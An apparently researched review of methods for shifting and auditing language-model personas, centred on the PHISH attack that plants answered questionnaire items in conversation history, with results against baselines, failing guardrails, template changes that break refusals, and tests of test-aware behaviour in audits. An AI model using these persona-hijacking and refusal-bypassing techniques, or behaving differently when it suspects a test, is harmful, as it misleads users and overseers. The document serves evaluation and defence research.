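The auditor can cause the behaviour it is supposed to find. In early versions of this test, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions about which authorities should know, so the target could follow the suggestion. A target that recognises the test may also behave more cautiously than it would with real users. The auditor's messages were often easy to distinguish from human ones, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human messages did.

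Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends back unrealistic messages before the target sees them. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models explicitly called the conversation a test. Several models also took less unprompted action. Transcripts suggested that some had missed opportunities for misbehaviour that were now less obvious, so a lower score in a more realistic test does not always mean a better-behaved model.

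Anthropic's audits include a score for "character drift". According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model averaged about 1.025 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.15 to 1.20 for earlier models. The audit used 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. An average of 1.025 could come from one session in 160 scoring 5 or from one in 40 scoring 2, with the rest scoring 1. An evaluator looking for rare but complete changes of persona would therefore need the distribution of scores and the transcripts behind the highest ones.

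Petri could be adapted for that purpose. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, explains how to add scoring dimensions with their own rubrics. The judge must cite specific messages to justify each score, so a person can check whether the target adopted a new character or only quoted one. Conversations can last up to 30 turns by default, which would also let an evaluator see whether a shift lasts beyond the prompt that caused it.

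## PHISH: shifting measured personality through conversation history

PHISH (Persona Hijacking via Implicit Steering in History) adds a block of prepared text to the conversation before the evaluation starts, whereas Petri's auditor writes each message in response to the target model's last reply. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used PHISH to reverse a model's personality as measured by questionnaires written for people. How much the results show about persona depends on what these questionnaires can measure in a model.

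### Personality questionnaires for models

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and irritability). They consist of short statements, called items, each relating to one trait. The model rates how accurately each item describes it, from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate".

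For most items, A scores 5 and E scores 1. Reverse-keyed items describe a low level of the trait, so A scores 1 and E scores 5. For example, "Love to daydream" counts towards openness and "Do not like poetry" counts against it, so a model that answers A to the first and E to the second scores 5 on both. The trait score is the average over the trait's items. If half the items are reverse-keyed, any model that always gives the same letter scores 3.

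Researchers disagree about whether these scores predict behaviour. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared questionnaire scores with the personality that a separate tool detected in social media posts written by the model. The same 2,250 prompts shaped both, so any agreement could come from the model following the same instructions in both tasks.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested 12 models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some earn points and others lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and task behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting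 for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on how often the models gave in to the user.

The Big Five may be too broad to predict specific behaviours, since even in humans the traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with any one of them. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the behaviour that each task measures. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. The Big Five still predicted nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that earlier answers in the context influence sycophantic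 behaviour directly. Questionnaire answers can therefore affect what a model does next, even if they are poor predictors of its behaviour elsewhere.

### How PHISH builds a history

Sandhan and colleagues call their task persona editing. A developer gives the model a personality through the system prompt, and an attacker tries to change it using only user messages. The attacker cannot edit the system prompt, the model's replies or its weights. The goal is a vector of five numbers, one per trait, with −1 meaning lower the trait, +1 meaning raise it and 0 meaning leave it alone. In the main experiments, the attacker tried to raise neuroticism and lower the other four traits.

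PHISH adds one user message containing questionnaire items already answered to match the opposite personality. The message doesn't describe a character or ask the model to become one. The items come from a larger pool in the same style as the test, and Sandhan and colleagues say the attacker never sees the test items.

PHISH samples personality items and sets each answer by a fixed rule. It isn't prompt search, because it doesn't score candidate prompts or keep the best one. The main experiments used 100 to 150 answered items, and the code that Jivnesh Sandhan published as *PHISH* offers only 100 or 150. Selection among prompts therefore probably contributed little to the results. However, the prompt resembles the test by design, because both consist of personality items with the same five answers.

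The system prompt the researchers print mostly describes an extravert and includes nothing about being organised or careful. For some of the five traits, PHISH may therefore have changed the model's usual answers rather than a personality the developer had assigned.

### The success metric

Sandhan and colleagues measure success with the Successful Trait Influence Rate (STIR):

$$\text{STIR}=\frac{100}{4\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\max\bigl(0,\;d_i\,(P_{\text{post},i}-P_{\text{pre},i})\bigr)$$

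Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of targeted traits, $d_i$ is the desired direction for trait $i$, and $P_{\text{pre},i}$ and $P_{\text{post},i}$ are that trait's scores before and after the attack. The 4 is the largest possible change on a scale from 1 to 5.

Suppose the five scores, in the order given above, change from (4.5, 4, 5, 4.5, 1.5) to (2, 2.5, 1, 2, 4). The shifts in the desired direction are 2.5, 1.5, 4, 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 13 out of a possible 20, so STIR is 65%.

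A model can get a middling STIR without its personality reversing. If its trait scores start at the extremes and it then answers "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" to everything, every score moves by 2 and STIR is 50%. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reverse-keyed items, giving any other single answer throughout has the same effect. The formula also counts movement in the wrong direction as zero, so random changes don't cancel out and tend to produce a small positive score.

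### Results on eight models

The researchers used three sets of items: the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), and statements from evaluations published by Anthropic. They compared PHISH with eight baselines. One filled the context with unrelated text, and another used gloomy metaphors that suggested the opposite personality. The other six adapted existing jailbreak methods and described the opposite personality openly or in disguise.

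Each cell in the table gives the STIR for PHISH, followed by that of the best baseline for that model and dataset.

| Model | BFI | MPI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.6 / 92.5 | 83.5 / 81.3 | 89.4 / 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 / 89.9 | 79.4 / 78.5 | 76.7 / 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.3 / 82.2 | 74.6 / 75.0 | 84.3 / 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.3 / 71.9 | 75.4 / 57.3 | 71.0 / 58.1 |
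| o3-mini | 76.7 / 91.3 | 67.1 / 72.5 | 73.1 / 87.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.8 / 72.1 | 66.7 / 65.3 | 69.8 / 69.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 / 80.6 | 68.1 / 75.0 | 52.3 / 81.9 |
| ChatHaruhi | 45.0 / 54.3 | 26.5 / 44.0 | 23.3 / 53.8 |

PHISH has the highest score in only ten of the 24 cells, although Sandhan and colleagues say it does best on most models and datasets. In four of those ten, its lead is less than one point. But it is a hard test to compare PHISH with the best of eight methods in every cell. Averaged over all 24 cells, PHISH scores 70.4%, while DrAttack, a baseline that describes the personality in separate pieces, scores 68.5%. PHISH is therefore about as effective as describing the desired character, even though it contains no such description.

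ChatHaruhi, a role-playing system, resisted PHISH best. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to its training on fixed characters and to the reference material it retrieves for each reply. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may respond differently.

### Growth over turns and the effect of guardrails

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o five answered items per turn, targeting one trait at a time. The trait moved further with each turn and could eventually reach the opposite extreme. The researchers built up this evidence deliberately, whereas Lu and colleagues studied unprompted drift.

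Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of such growth. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers from personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The probability of an answer matching the persona followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then sharply, then levelling off. They model this with Bayes' rule:

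$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Here $c$ is the target persona, $c'$ is any other behaviour, and $x$ is the set of examples. The first term on the right is the model's initial tendency, and the second is the evidence from the examples.

In a simplified example, the persona starts with a probability of 1%, or log-odds of −4.6, and every answered item adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The probability is 10% after 12 items, 50% after 23 and 90% after 34. An evaluator who stopped after 12 items might conclude that the language model was stable. In Bigelow and colleagues' fitted model, later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, but the curve has the same general shape. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities on held-out data.

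This account also helps explain the guardrail results. One defence placed five answered items matching the original personality before the test, which delayed the shift but did not prevent it. In the simplified example, five opposing items would lower the log-odds by 1, and an attacker could offset that by adding five more items. Warnings before and after the user's message worked best, but they also failed once the history was long enough. The third defence paraphrased the attack, which sometimes restored the original personality and sometimes left the attack fully effective.

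### Copying answers or adopting a character

A model can continue a pattern of questionnaire answers without taking on a character. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same research group, found direct evidence of such copying. It had models answer the 120 MPI items in one conversation and changed all their previous answers to C, the neutral option. Before the change, the models had chosen C only two or three times. With the altered history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. A run of neutral answers suggests hardly any personality, so these models were probably copying the letter.

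Repeating one letter cannot explain the highest PHISH scores. Such repetition would give a STIR of at most 50% on a balanced questionnaire, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 95.6% on the BFI. PHISH histories also contain both A and E, depending on the item, unlike the prompts in the RESGA and SAEGA experiments that may simply have planted an answer letter. The attack sometimes still worked against the paraphrasing defence, which can replace the wording of the answers.

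The model could instead learn a rule for answering this kind of item. Sandhan and colleagues tested parts of the history separately on four models, using ten items and trying to lower extraversion:

| Items in the history | Answers | STIR for extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Introverted | about 100% |
| Extraversion | Random | 10–40% |
| Agreeableness | Disagreeable | 1–10% |
| Agreeableness | Random | No effect |

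Adding a short explanation to each introverted answer made no difference. The random answers to extraversion items do not describe an introvert, so the shift they caused looks more like imitation of the answers. The third row is evidence that the model was neither repeating the letters from the agreeableness items nor adopting a generally cold, unfriendly character, since either should have changed the extraversion score more. The model seems to have learned mainly how to answer items about the trait in the history, at least when the history had only ten items.

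Other traits also changed when the researchers targeted extraversion. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.94 with openness and −0.88 with neuroticism, compared with 0.43 and −0.36 in people. These correlations don't measure how far the traits moved, so they don't contradict the small effect in the third row. The negative correlation with neuroticism is further evidence against copying one letter, which would tend to move both traits in the same direction.

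A character could explain these links, but so could a simple rule of choosing the less flattering answer, which would lower the first four traits and raise neuroticism. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can recognise which trait an item measures from its wording and then give socially desirable answers. When they rewrote items to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent. PHISH may partly reverse this preference for desirable answers.

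Sandhan and colleagues argue that PHISH is more than ordinary in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt), because unrelated text and gloomy metaphors had little effect on most models. But neither baseline contains example answers, so neither tests whether in-context learning explains the effect. Bigelow and colleagues' curve doesn't settle the question either. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of their items and "No" for the other half, so repeating one word can't explain the result. But the examples and the test shared a format, so the model could have inferred either a character or a rule for answering.

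The reasoning tests are also ambiguous. With the PHISH history in place, four models lost between one and six percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and one common-sense benchmark. Losses this small make a general breakdown unlikely, but they do not show that the models became the careless character implied by the answers, since such a character might be expected to make more mistakes.

### Free-text scenarios and behaviour

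The paper's best evidence for a change of character comes from 30 to 45 written scenarios in tutoring, mental health support and customer service. Four models described how they would respond, with and without the PHISH history. GPT-5 and human raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on one trait. STIR was at most about 30% on these scenarios, compared with roughly 80% on the questionnaires.

PHISH clearly changed some individual responses. Asked about a sarcastic customer, DeepSeek-V3 originally proposed a calm apology, but after PHISH it proposed retaliating and winning the argument. This is hard to explain as copying answers from the conversation history, which contained no instructions for dealing with customers. In another example, PHISH was meant to make Gemini 2.0 Flash more anxious, but both GPT-5 and the human rater scored it as less anxious.

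The researchers told GPT-5 which response came after the attack and which way each trait was supposed to move, which could have biased its scores. The human raters saw the responses in random order, and their scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.87, so this bias probably does not explain the whole effect. The metric, STIR, could also inflate the effect. If the researchers calculated it for each scenario before averaging, ratings that randomly changed by −1, 0 or +1 would produce a score of about 8% without any real shift.

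These scenarios are still self-report, because the model describes what it would do. Many also spell out the choice between a warm and a cold response, which makes the trait easy to recognise. A behavioural test would put the sarcastic customer in the conversation and score the model's actual reply.

Han and colleagues' tasks would provide a second test. After a history of disagreeable answers, a model that had adopted the character should give in to the user less often on them, while one that had only learned to answer questionnaires should behave as before. The comparison should include an equally long history of random answers, to measure the effect of the added text alone.

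Song and colleagues measure the probability a model assigns to prewritten replies to real user queries, using human ratings to link the replies to traits. This method requires neither self-reports nor judges. For eight open models, the ranking of the Big Five traits from these probabilities had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the BFI ranking, while two versions of the BFI had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. Prompts that assigned a demographic persona changed the questionnaire scores in the expected way but had no corresponding effect on the probabilities. If a PHISH history did change the probabilities, that would be much stronger evidence of a new persona than a high STIR on another questionnaire.

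## How to tell whether a persona shift is robust

PHISH changed questionnaire scores a great deal and written responses much less. Any search can leave the same gap between its own score and the model's wider behaviour. A robust shift is a change of persona that survives new questions, rewording, later turns and measures the search did not optimise. An evaluator can check for one by asking four questions in order:

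1. Did the internal measure move more than it does with random directions and random prompts?
2. Did behaviour move on a measure the search did not use?
3. Does the shift hold for new questions, rewording, other languages and later turns?
4. Did the default change, or is the model playing a role on request?

The first question takes the least work to answer because it requires only activations. Each later question requires more replies, and an early failure can make the later tests unnecessary. An evaluator without access to the model's internals has to start with the second question, but can still use random prompts as a baseline for whatever score the search used. Some of the best tests come from research on training characters into models or removing them, rather than from work on prompt search.

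### Random directions and random prompts

Any added text changes a model's activations, so a prompt will nearly always cause some movement along a persona direction. Suppose a prompt raises the projection onto a sarcasm direction by 3.0, and the evaluator finds that the changes along 100 random directions average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sarcasm shift is six standard deviations from the average, which is very unusual. If the standard deviation were 2.5, the same shift would be only 1.2 standard deviations away, and the prompt would have moved the activations a long way in general.

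Random directions can be too easy a comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In Lu and colleagues' persona space, for example, a few components accounted for most of the variance. A persona direction probably overlaps with such components, while a random one mostly misses them. An irrelevant prompt might therefore change the persona projection more than the projection onto a random direction. The evaluator can check this by measuring the persona projection for many irrelevant prompts of the same length.

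The choice of irrelevant prompts matters too. As a baseline for PHISH, Sandhan and colleagues used random text that combines a Python function for prime numbers, a German sentence about a treaty, placeholder Latin and directions for using a skin serum. This baseline tests whether unrelated text disturbs the model, but it doesn't resemble a list of answered questionnaire items. A closer control keeps the format and changes only the part that is supposed to cause the shift, as when the researchers gave the items random answers.

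Ordinary prompts can have large effects. Park and colleagues measured how often a fixed jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2-13B-chat, an older open model. It succeeded 14% of the time in the model's default state. They then tested it with each of 15 role prompts that users had shared online, none of them optimised to affect safety. The change in the success rate ranged from −10 percentage points with a performance engineer prompt to +50 with a philosophy tutor prompt. If an automated search found a prompt that raised the same rate by 30 points, its effect would be smaller than the philosophy tutor's, even if it was large compared with that of random text.

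A direction can also become less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. Park and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate successful from failed attacks using the activations just before the reply. The training data came from the default state and five personality prompts, and across those six states the average projection had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate. On 15 user-shared role prompts, the correlation fell to 0.61, while a probe trained on the role prompts themselves reached 0.85. A correlation over six points is imprecise, but the drop suggests that the first probe had partly learned the style of its training prompts. Searches often produce text even less like the examples used to find the direction, so the drop in accuracy could be greater.

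### Behaviour on a separate measure

A clear internal signal may have little influence on what the model writes. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop showing a persona even when a prompt asks for it. Their method, PACE, finds a persona direction from pairs of responses, then adjusts the model's weights so that prompts requesting the persona produce a lower projection onto that direction.

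To choose a layer, the researchers checked how well the projection separated prompts for the persona from prompts for a desirable alternative, and then tested the effect of steering. For hallucination in Gemma-4-12B, the projection at layer 42 separated the two groups perfectly, but steering against the direction at that layer lowered the hallucination score only from 96.8 to 95.3 out of 100. By comparison, steering at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered sycophancy from 100 to 56.8. A prompt search that used the Gemma direction could therefore find a prompt that scores very well on the projection but changes the replies very little.

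The behavioural measure also has to detect broken output. Li and colleagues score forgetting from 0 to 100, where 100 means an LLM judge finds no trace of the persona. In a short training run on impoliteness, two older unlearning methods scored 73.7 and 75.0, compared with about 5 for the original model. But the models trained with these methods had mostly stopped producing usable text. Their response quality was about 1 out of 100, and the judge could rate only 19 of the first model's 250 replies and three of the second's. A prompt found by search could also lower a trait score by breaking the model, so an evaluator should report response quality and the number of replies the judge could rate.

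Multiple-choice tests also need a check for bias toward particular answer letters, which may have affected the RESGA and SAEGA results. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that their small models chose the first letter shown about 95% of the time, whatever it stood for. They therefore presented every four-option question in four rotated orders, so that each option appeared once under each letter, and added up each option's log-probabilities across the four orders.

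An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and its log-probability for A is higher by 4 when A is the sycophantic answer and by 2 when B is. The model picks A both times, so its sycophancy rate is 50% and it looks neutral. The average of the two differences, 3, is its preference for the letter A. Half the gap between them, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, is its preference for the sycophantic answer. The sycophancy rate misses this second preference because the stronger preference for A determines both answers.

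Even this method fails if the model is no longer likely to answer with a letter. One of Minder and colleagues' models gave the four answer letters a total probability of 0.599 before further training on an educational dataset, and 0.135 afterwards. The researchers then had the model give its answer by completing a sentence. An optimised prompt could also lower the letters' total probability, so an evaluator should check that they still receive most of the probability.

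*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's traits from its replies to ordinary user messages, without using answer letters or questionnaires. The researchers give the model two traits from a list of about 150 and tell it to adopt one without naming it. The model then replies to a user message, and a judge decides which trait it chose. From 25,000 such replies, the researchers calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess rankings.

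They used this to study three small models that they had trained to take on new characters. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other before training, and 0.87 after training towards the same loving character. The training had encouraged certain traits, but the models also became less likely to choose the opposite ones. An evaluator could run the same test on a model using a prompt found by search, to see whether the prompt affects related traits that the search did not target.

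### New questions, wording, languages and turns

A prompt may work only on the questions used to find it. Li and colleagues kept 50 of their 200 questions for testing and wrote five new instructions to request each persona. They later wrote another 50 questions, with five more instructions per persona, before seeing any model's answers to them. On this second set, the original Llama-3.1-8B had forgetting scores between 2.0 and 51.5 for the five personas, while the model trained with PACE scored between 95.0 and 100. Fixing the questions in advance prevented the researchers from choosing ones that favoured their method, even unintentionally.

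Five instructions and 50 questions produce 250 replies, but the replies are not independent. If the five replies to each question always agreed, the 250 replies would contain no more information than 50. For a rate near 50%, the standard error would then be about seven percentage points instead of three. Li and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate confidence intervals.

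Rewording a prompt can show whether its effect depends on its meaning or its exact phrasing. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each of five personality prompts, and kept only those that an automatic measure rated as close in meaning to the original. They then repeated the jailbreak test on Llama-2-13B-chat, where the success rate without a personality prompt was 14%. The table gives success rates in percent.

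| Personality prompt | Original wording | Average of ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38 | 46.8 |
| Neuroticism | 22 | 36.8 |
| Extraversion | 18 | 34.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 14 | 20.0 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 18.4 |

The order of the traits stayed the same, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variance among the paraphrases. Park and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a persona prompt has a consistent effect when the model and attack are fixed. But for all five traits, the paraphrases had a higher average rate than the original wording, by a mean of about 12 points. If the originals were typical wordings, all five would fall below the paraphrase average only about one time in 32. Paraphrasing the agreeableness prompt changed its effect from making the model safer than its default to making it slightly less safe.

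The ranking of the personas is therefore more reliable than the size of any one effect. These prompts did not come from a search. A prompt that a search selected for its strength is more likely to weaken when reworded, as the evolved persona descriptions did.

Li and colleagues translated the instructions and questions for the impolite persona into Chinese, French, Spanish and German to test other languages. PACE kept a forgetting score of 100 in all of them. An older method, NPO, scored 37.0 in English, 91.0 in Chinese and about 72 in the other three. An evaluator who tested NPO only in Chinese would have thought the persona was almost gone. Li and colleagues did not measure response quality in this test, so worse replies may explain some of the difference. The result suggests translating a prompt found by search and testing it separately in each language, with a baseline for each.

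The test of later turns followed each of 50 questions with four scripted messages, all written before the model replied. The messages stayed on the same subject and did not ask for the persona, but the system prompt requesting it remained in place. Over the five turns, PACE's forgetting score for sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 95.0. The score for hallucination dropped to 86.5 at the second and third turns, then recovered to 92.0. The other three personas stayed at 98 or above.

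In their instructions for writing these scripts, the researchers also request a standalone version of the last question. This would help test a prompt found by search. If the persona appears at the fifth turn but not when the same question opens a new conversation with the same prompt, the conversation history contributed to the persona.

Five turns may be too few, however. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, cites 2024 work in which models drifted significantly from an assigned persona within about eight turns. The scripts should also include ordinary tasks, since these brought Qwen back to its default persona in one of Lu and colleagues' case studies.

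### A changed default or a role on request

A prompt does not alter the model's weights, so the default assistant will return in a new conversation. The fourth question is therefore whether the character remains when the user asks the model to stop acting while the prompt is still in place. If the model immediately answers as the usual assistant, it was probably playing a role. If the character remains, the prompt has changed the model's default behavior in that conversation.

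Maiya and colleagues tested this with 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, poetic and misaligned ones, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each persona into the model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to prefer in-character answers written by a stronger model over its own ordinary answers. In the second, it trained on 10,000 of its own reflections about its character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers compared the result with the first stage alone, a system prompt describing the persona, and steering.

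Each version answered 500 ordinary prompts. The researchers then repeated the test eight times, each with a different added instruction to break character. To see what remained of the persona, they trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas from the original answers and applied it to the answers given after those instructions. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes.

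Personas set by a system prompt were the most fragile and often reverted to the usual assistant. Steering did much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained personas held up best on average, and the second stage of training improved them further. The system prompt result is the most relevant to prompt search, since it suggests that readable persona descriptions, such as those from a genetic search, will often fail this test.

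The eight instructions test two different things. Some ask the model to answer as its real self, and a model whose default has changed can obey these and stay in character. Others ask for a neutral tone or the style of a helpful assistant, so the model can stay in character only by disobeying the user. The average over all eight combines a changed default with resistance to instructions, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately.

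A prompt made of unusual tokens could make a model worse at following instructions in general, and the model might then stay in character only because it ignored the request to stop. The evaluator could check for this by adding an unrelated instruction, such as a limit of three sentences. If the model ignores that as well, the test has not shown that the model's default persona changed.

Another limitation is that the classifier must assign every answer to one of the 11 personas, even if the answer is in the default assistant's voice. Adding the default assistant as a twelfth class would make the classifier better suited to a prompt search.

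A persona can also persist in a distorted form. A model acting as judge found the fully trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78.4% to 94.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. One steered answer from Llama was clearly sarcastic but broke down into long strings of hyphenated capitals. Maiya and colleagues note that using other models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. They also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

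In a second test, the original model answered the first message as the default assistant, and the trained model then replied when the user asked to hear more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for the second reply.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After the first stage alone, the models more often copied the assistant's voice from the previous reply. An evaluator could adapt this test by inserting a reply in the default assistant voice after a prompt found by search, then asking the model to continue. If the model returns to the character, the prompt can overcome at least one such reply.

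Another check is to test the model without its usual chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models, inserting reflections by an ethical persona into about 10% of the pre-training documents, and ran this test after post-training. Their paper describes the test both as removing the template and as replacing the special token for the assistant's turn with the ordinary word.

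Changing the template broke jailbreak refusals in every model compared, including those trained without the reflections, but barely affected the models' choices on moral dilemmas and on questions about the persona's principles. Refusals thus seem to depend on the template more than these choices do, which is another reason not to use the refusal rate as a measure of persona.

However, the researchers measured choices and refusals differently. They calculated the models' choices from the probabilities of fixed options, but counted a refusal as broken if any of five written replies was harmful. The second measure exaggerates small changes. If the chance of a harmful reply rose from 2% to 10%, the chance of at least one harmful reply in five attempts would rise from 10% to 41%.

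The template check is especially important for ActGCG, which matches activations at the template's tokens. A suffix optimised for those positions could lose its effect when an application uses a different template. A persona that persists when the template changes is less likely to depend on one arrangement of tokens.

### Two selection effects

As in the RESGA and SAEGA comparison, the best of many prompts may owe part of its score to chance. Suppose that 100 unrelated prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 50 questions. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of

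$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx0.071$$

or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 100 such rates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 68%. On 50 new questions, its expected score is 50%.

More questions reduce this effect and more prompts increase it. With 200 questions per prompt, the best of 100 prompts would score about 59%. With 50 questions per prompt, the best of 1,000 would score about 73%. Prompts in a real search are often small variations on each other, so 1,000 of them may behave like fewer unrelated ones. The calculation is still a useful warning for searches that test thousands of candidates.

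The second effect comes from counting the best of several attempts. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is:

$$1-(1-0.1)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% for five attempts and 93% for 25, the number of prompts per target in the investigator-agent experiments. A best-of-25 rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how often an attacker with 25 attempts will succeed, but not of how often a single prompt works.

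Fresh questions remove the first effect only if the evaluator uses them once, after choosing the final prompt. Because of both effects, the methods being compared also need equal search budgets. If the best of 100 optimised prompts scores 70%, it should be compared with the best of 100 random prompts. That might score 68%, which would reduce an apparent gain of 20 points to two. Li and colleagues gave their methods roughly equal budgets, with 12 settings of PACE and about 15 of each rival method except one. Reporting the number of attempts and the success rate of a single attempt lets readers judge how much selection contributed.

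The strongest test in *LLM Persona Unlearning* shows how to separate selection from a real effect. Another language model tried to bring back each removed persona by rewriting the text around a question five times in a row. It could read the earlier replies but not the judge's scores. Its instructions also prohibited supplying an answer to copy or turning the task into quoting or describing a character. These prohibitions are meant to rule out the rewriting tasks that investigator agents used.

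The judge rated how strongly each reply showed the persona, from 0 to 4, and the researchers kept the highest of the five ratings. The forgetting score is 25 × (4 − the average rating). For sycophancy, the score fell from 99.5 with one standard prompt to 75.5, and for hallucination it fell from 90.5 to 70.5. It stayed at 91.5 or above for the other three personas.

Converted back into ratings, the scores rose from 0.02 to 0.98 for sycophancy and from 0.38 to 1.18 for hallucination. The highest of five ratings cannot be greater than their sum, so if the rewritten prompts worked no better than the standard prompt, the highest rating would average at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for sycophancy and 5 × 0.38 = 1.9 for hallucination. The sycophancy rating is far above its limit, so rewriting the prompt probably did bring back some of the persona. The hallucination rating is below its limit, so choosing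 the strongest of five replies could explain the whole increase.

### How the search and pressure methods compare

The table shows how far researchers have tested each method against the four questions. "Tested" means that they ran a suitable test, whether or not the shift passed.

| Method | Random controls | Separate behavioural measure | New questions, wording, languages and turns | Changed default or role |
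|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESGA and SAEGA | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| ActGCG | Partly tested | Tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Genetic search | Untested | Tested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Investigator agents | Untested | Partly tested | Untested | Untested |
| PHISH | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |

RESGA and SAEGA have the most relevant control for the first question, a search along a random direction, but it does not cover ordinary irrelevant prompts. ActGCG has a different kind of control, comparisons with real steering and soft suffixes, which show how close a text suffix can come to its target. PHISH has controls with random text and random answers, but only for questionnaire scores. The genetic search and the investigator agents work from the target model's outputs, so there was no projection to test.

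The second column is the fullest because every paper has to show some effect on behaviour. ActGCG optimises activations, and a separate language detector checks the replies, but the behaviour tested is answering in German rather than adopting a persona. The genetic search optimised refusals, and its developers also measured harmful answers. The other three are only partly tested. Answer letters may have affected the RESGA and SAEGA results, and the investigator agents' final judge applied the same rubrics that were used to train them. In the PHISH scenarios, the models described what they would do instead of doing it.

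For most of the methods, there is some evidence that the shift holds on new questions, and for the genetic search and PHISH there is also evidence that it holds after rewording. Evidence is most lacking for other languages and later turns. PHISH builds up its effect over several turns, but this does not show whether the shift would last through ordinary conversation afterwards. For investigator agents, success means that a prompt produces one target response, so the experiments do not show whether the persona would carry over to a different question.

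PHISH is the only method with partial evidence on the fourth question. The system prompt told the model to keep strictly to its assigned personality, even if a user tried to change it, but a long enough conversation history overcame this instruction and further warnings. These instructions came before the shift or together with it, though, and nobody asked the model to drop the new character once it had appeared.

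The gaps in testing largely reflect each method's purpose. A jailbreak needs only one harmful reply, so its developers have little reason to test whether a character lasts or whether the model would give it up on request. Developers who train a character into a model want it to last, so the most direct tests of the fourth question come from their work. An evaluator who has the final prompts and access to the same model can run most of the missing tests without a new search, by adding new questions, translations, ordinary follow-up tasks and instructions to break character.
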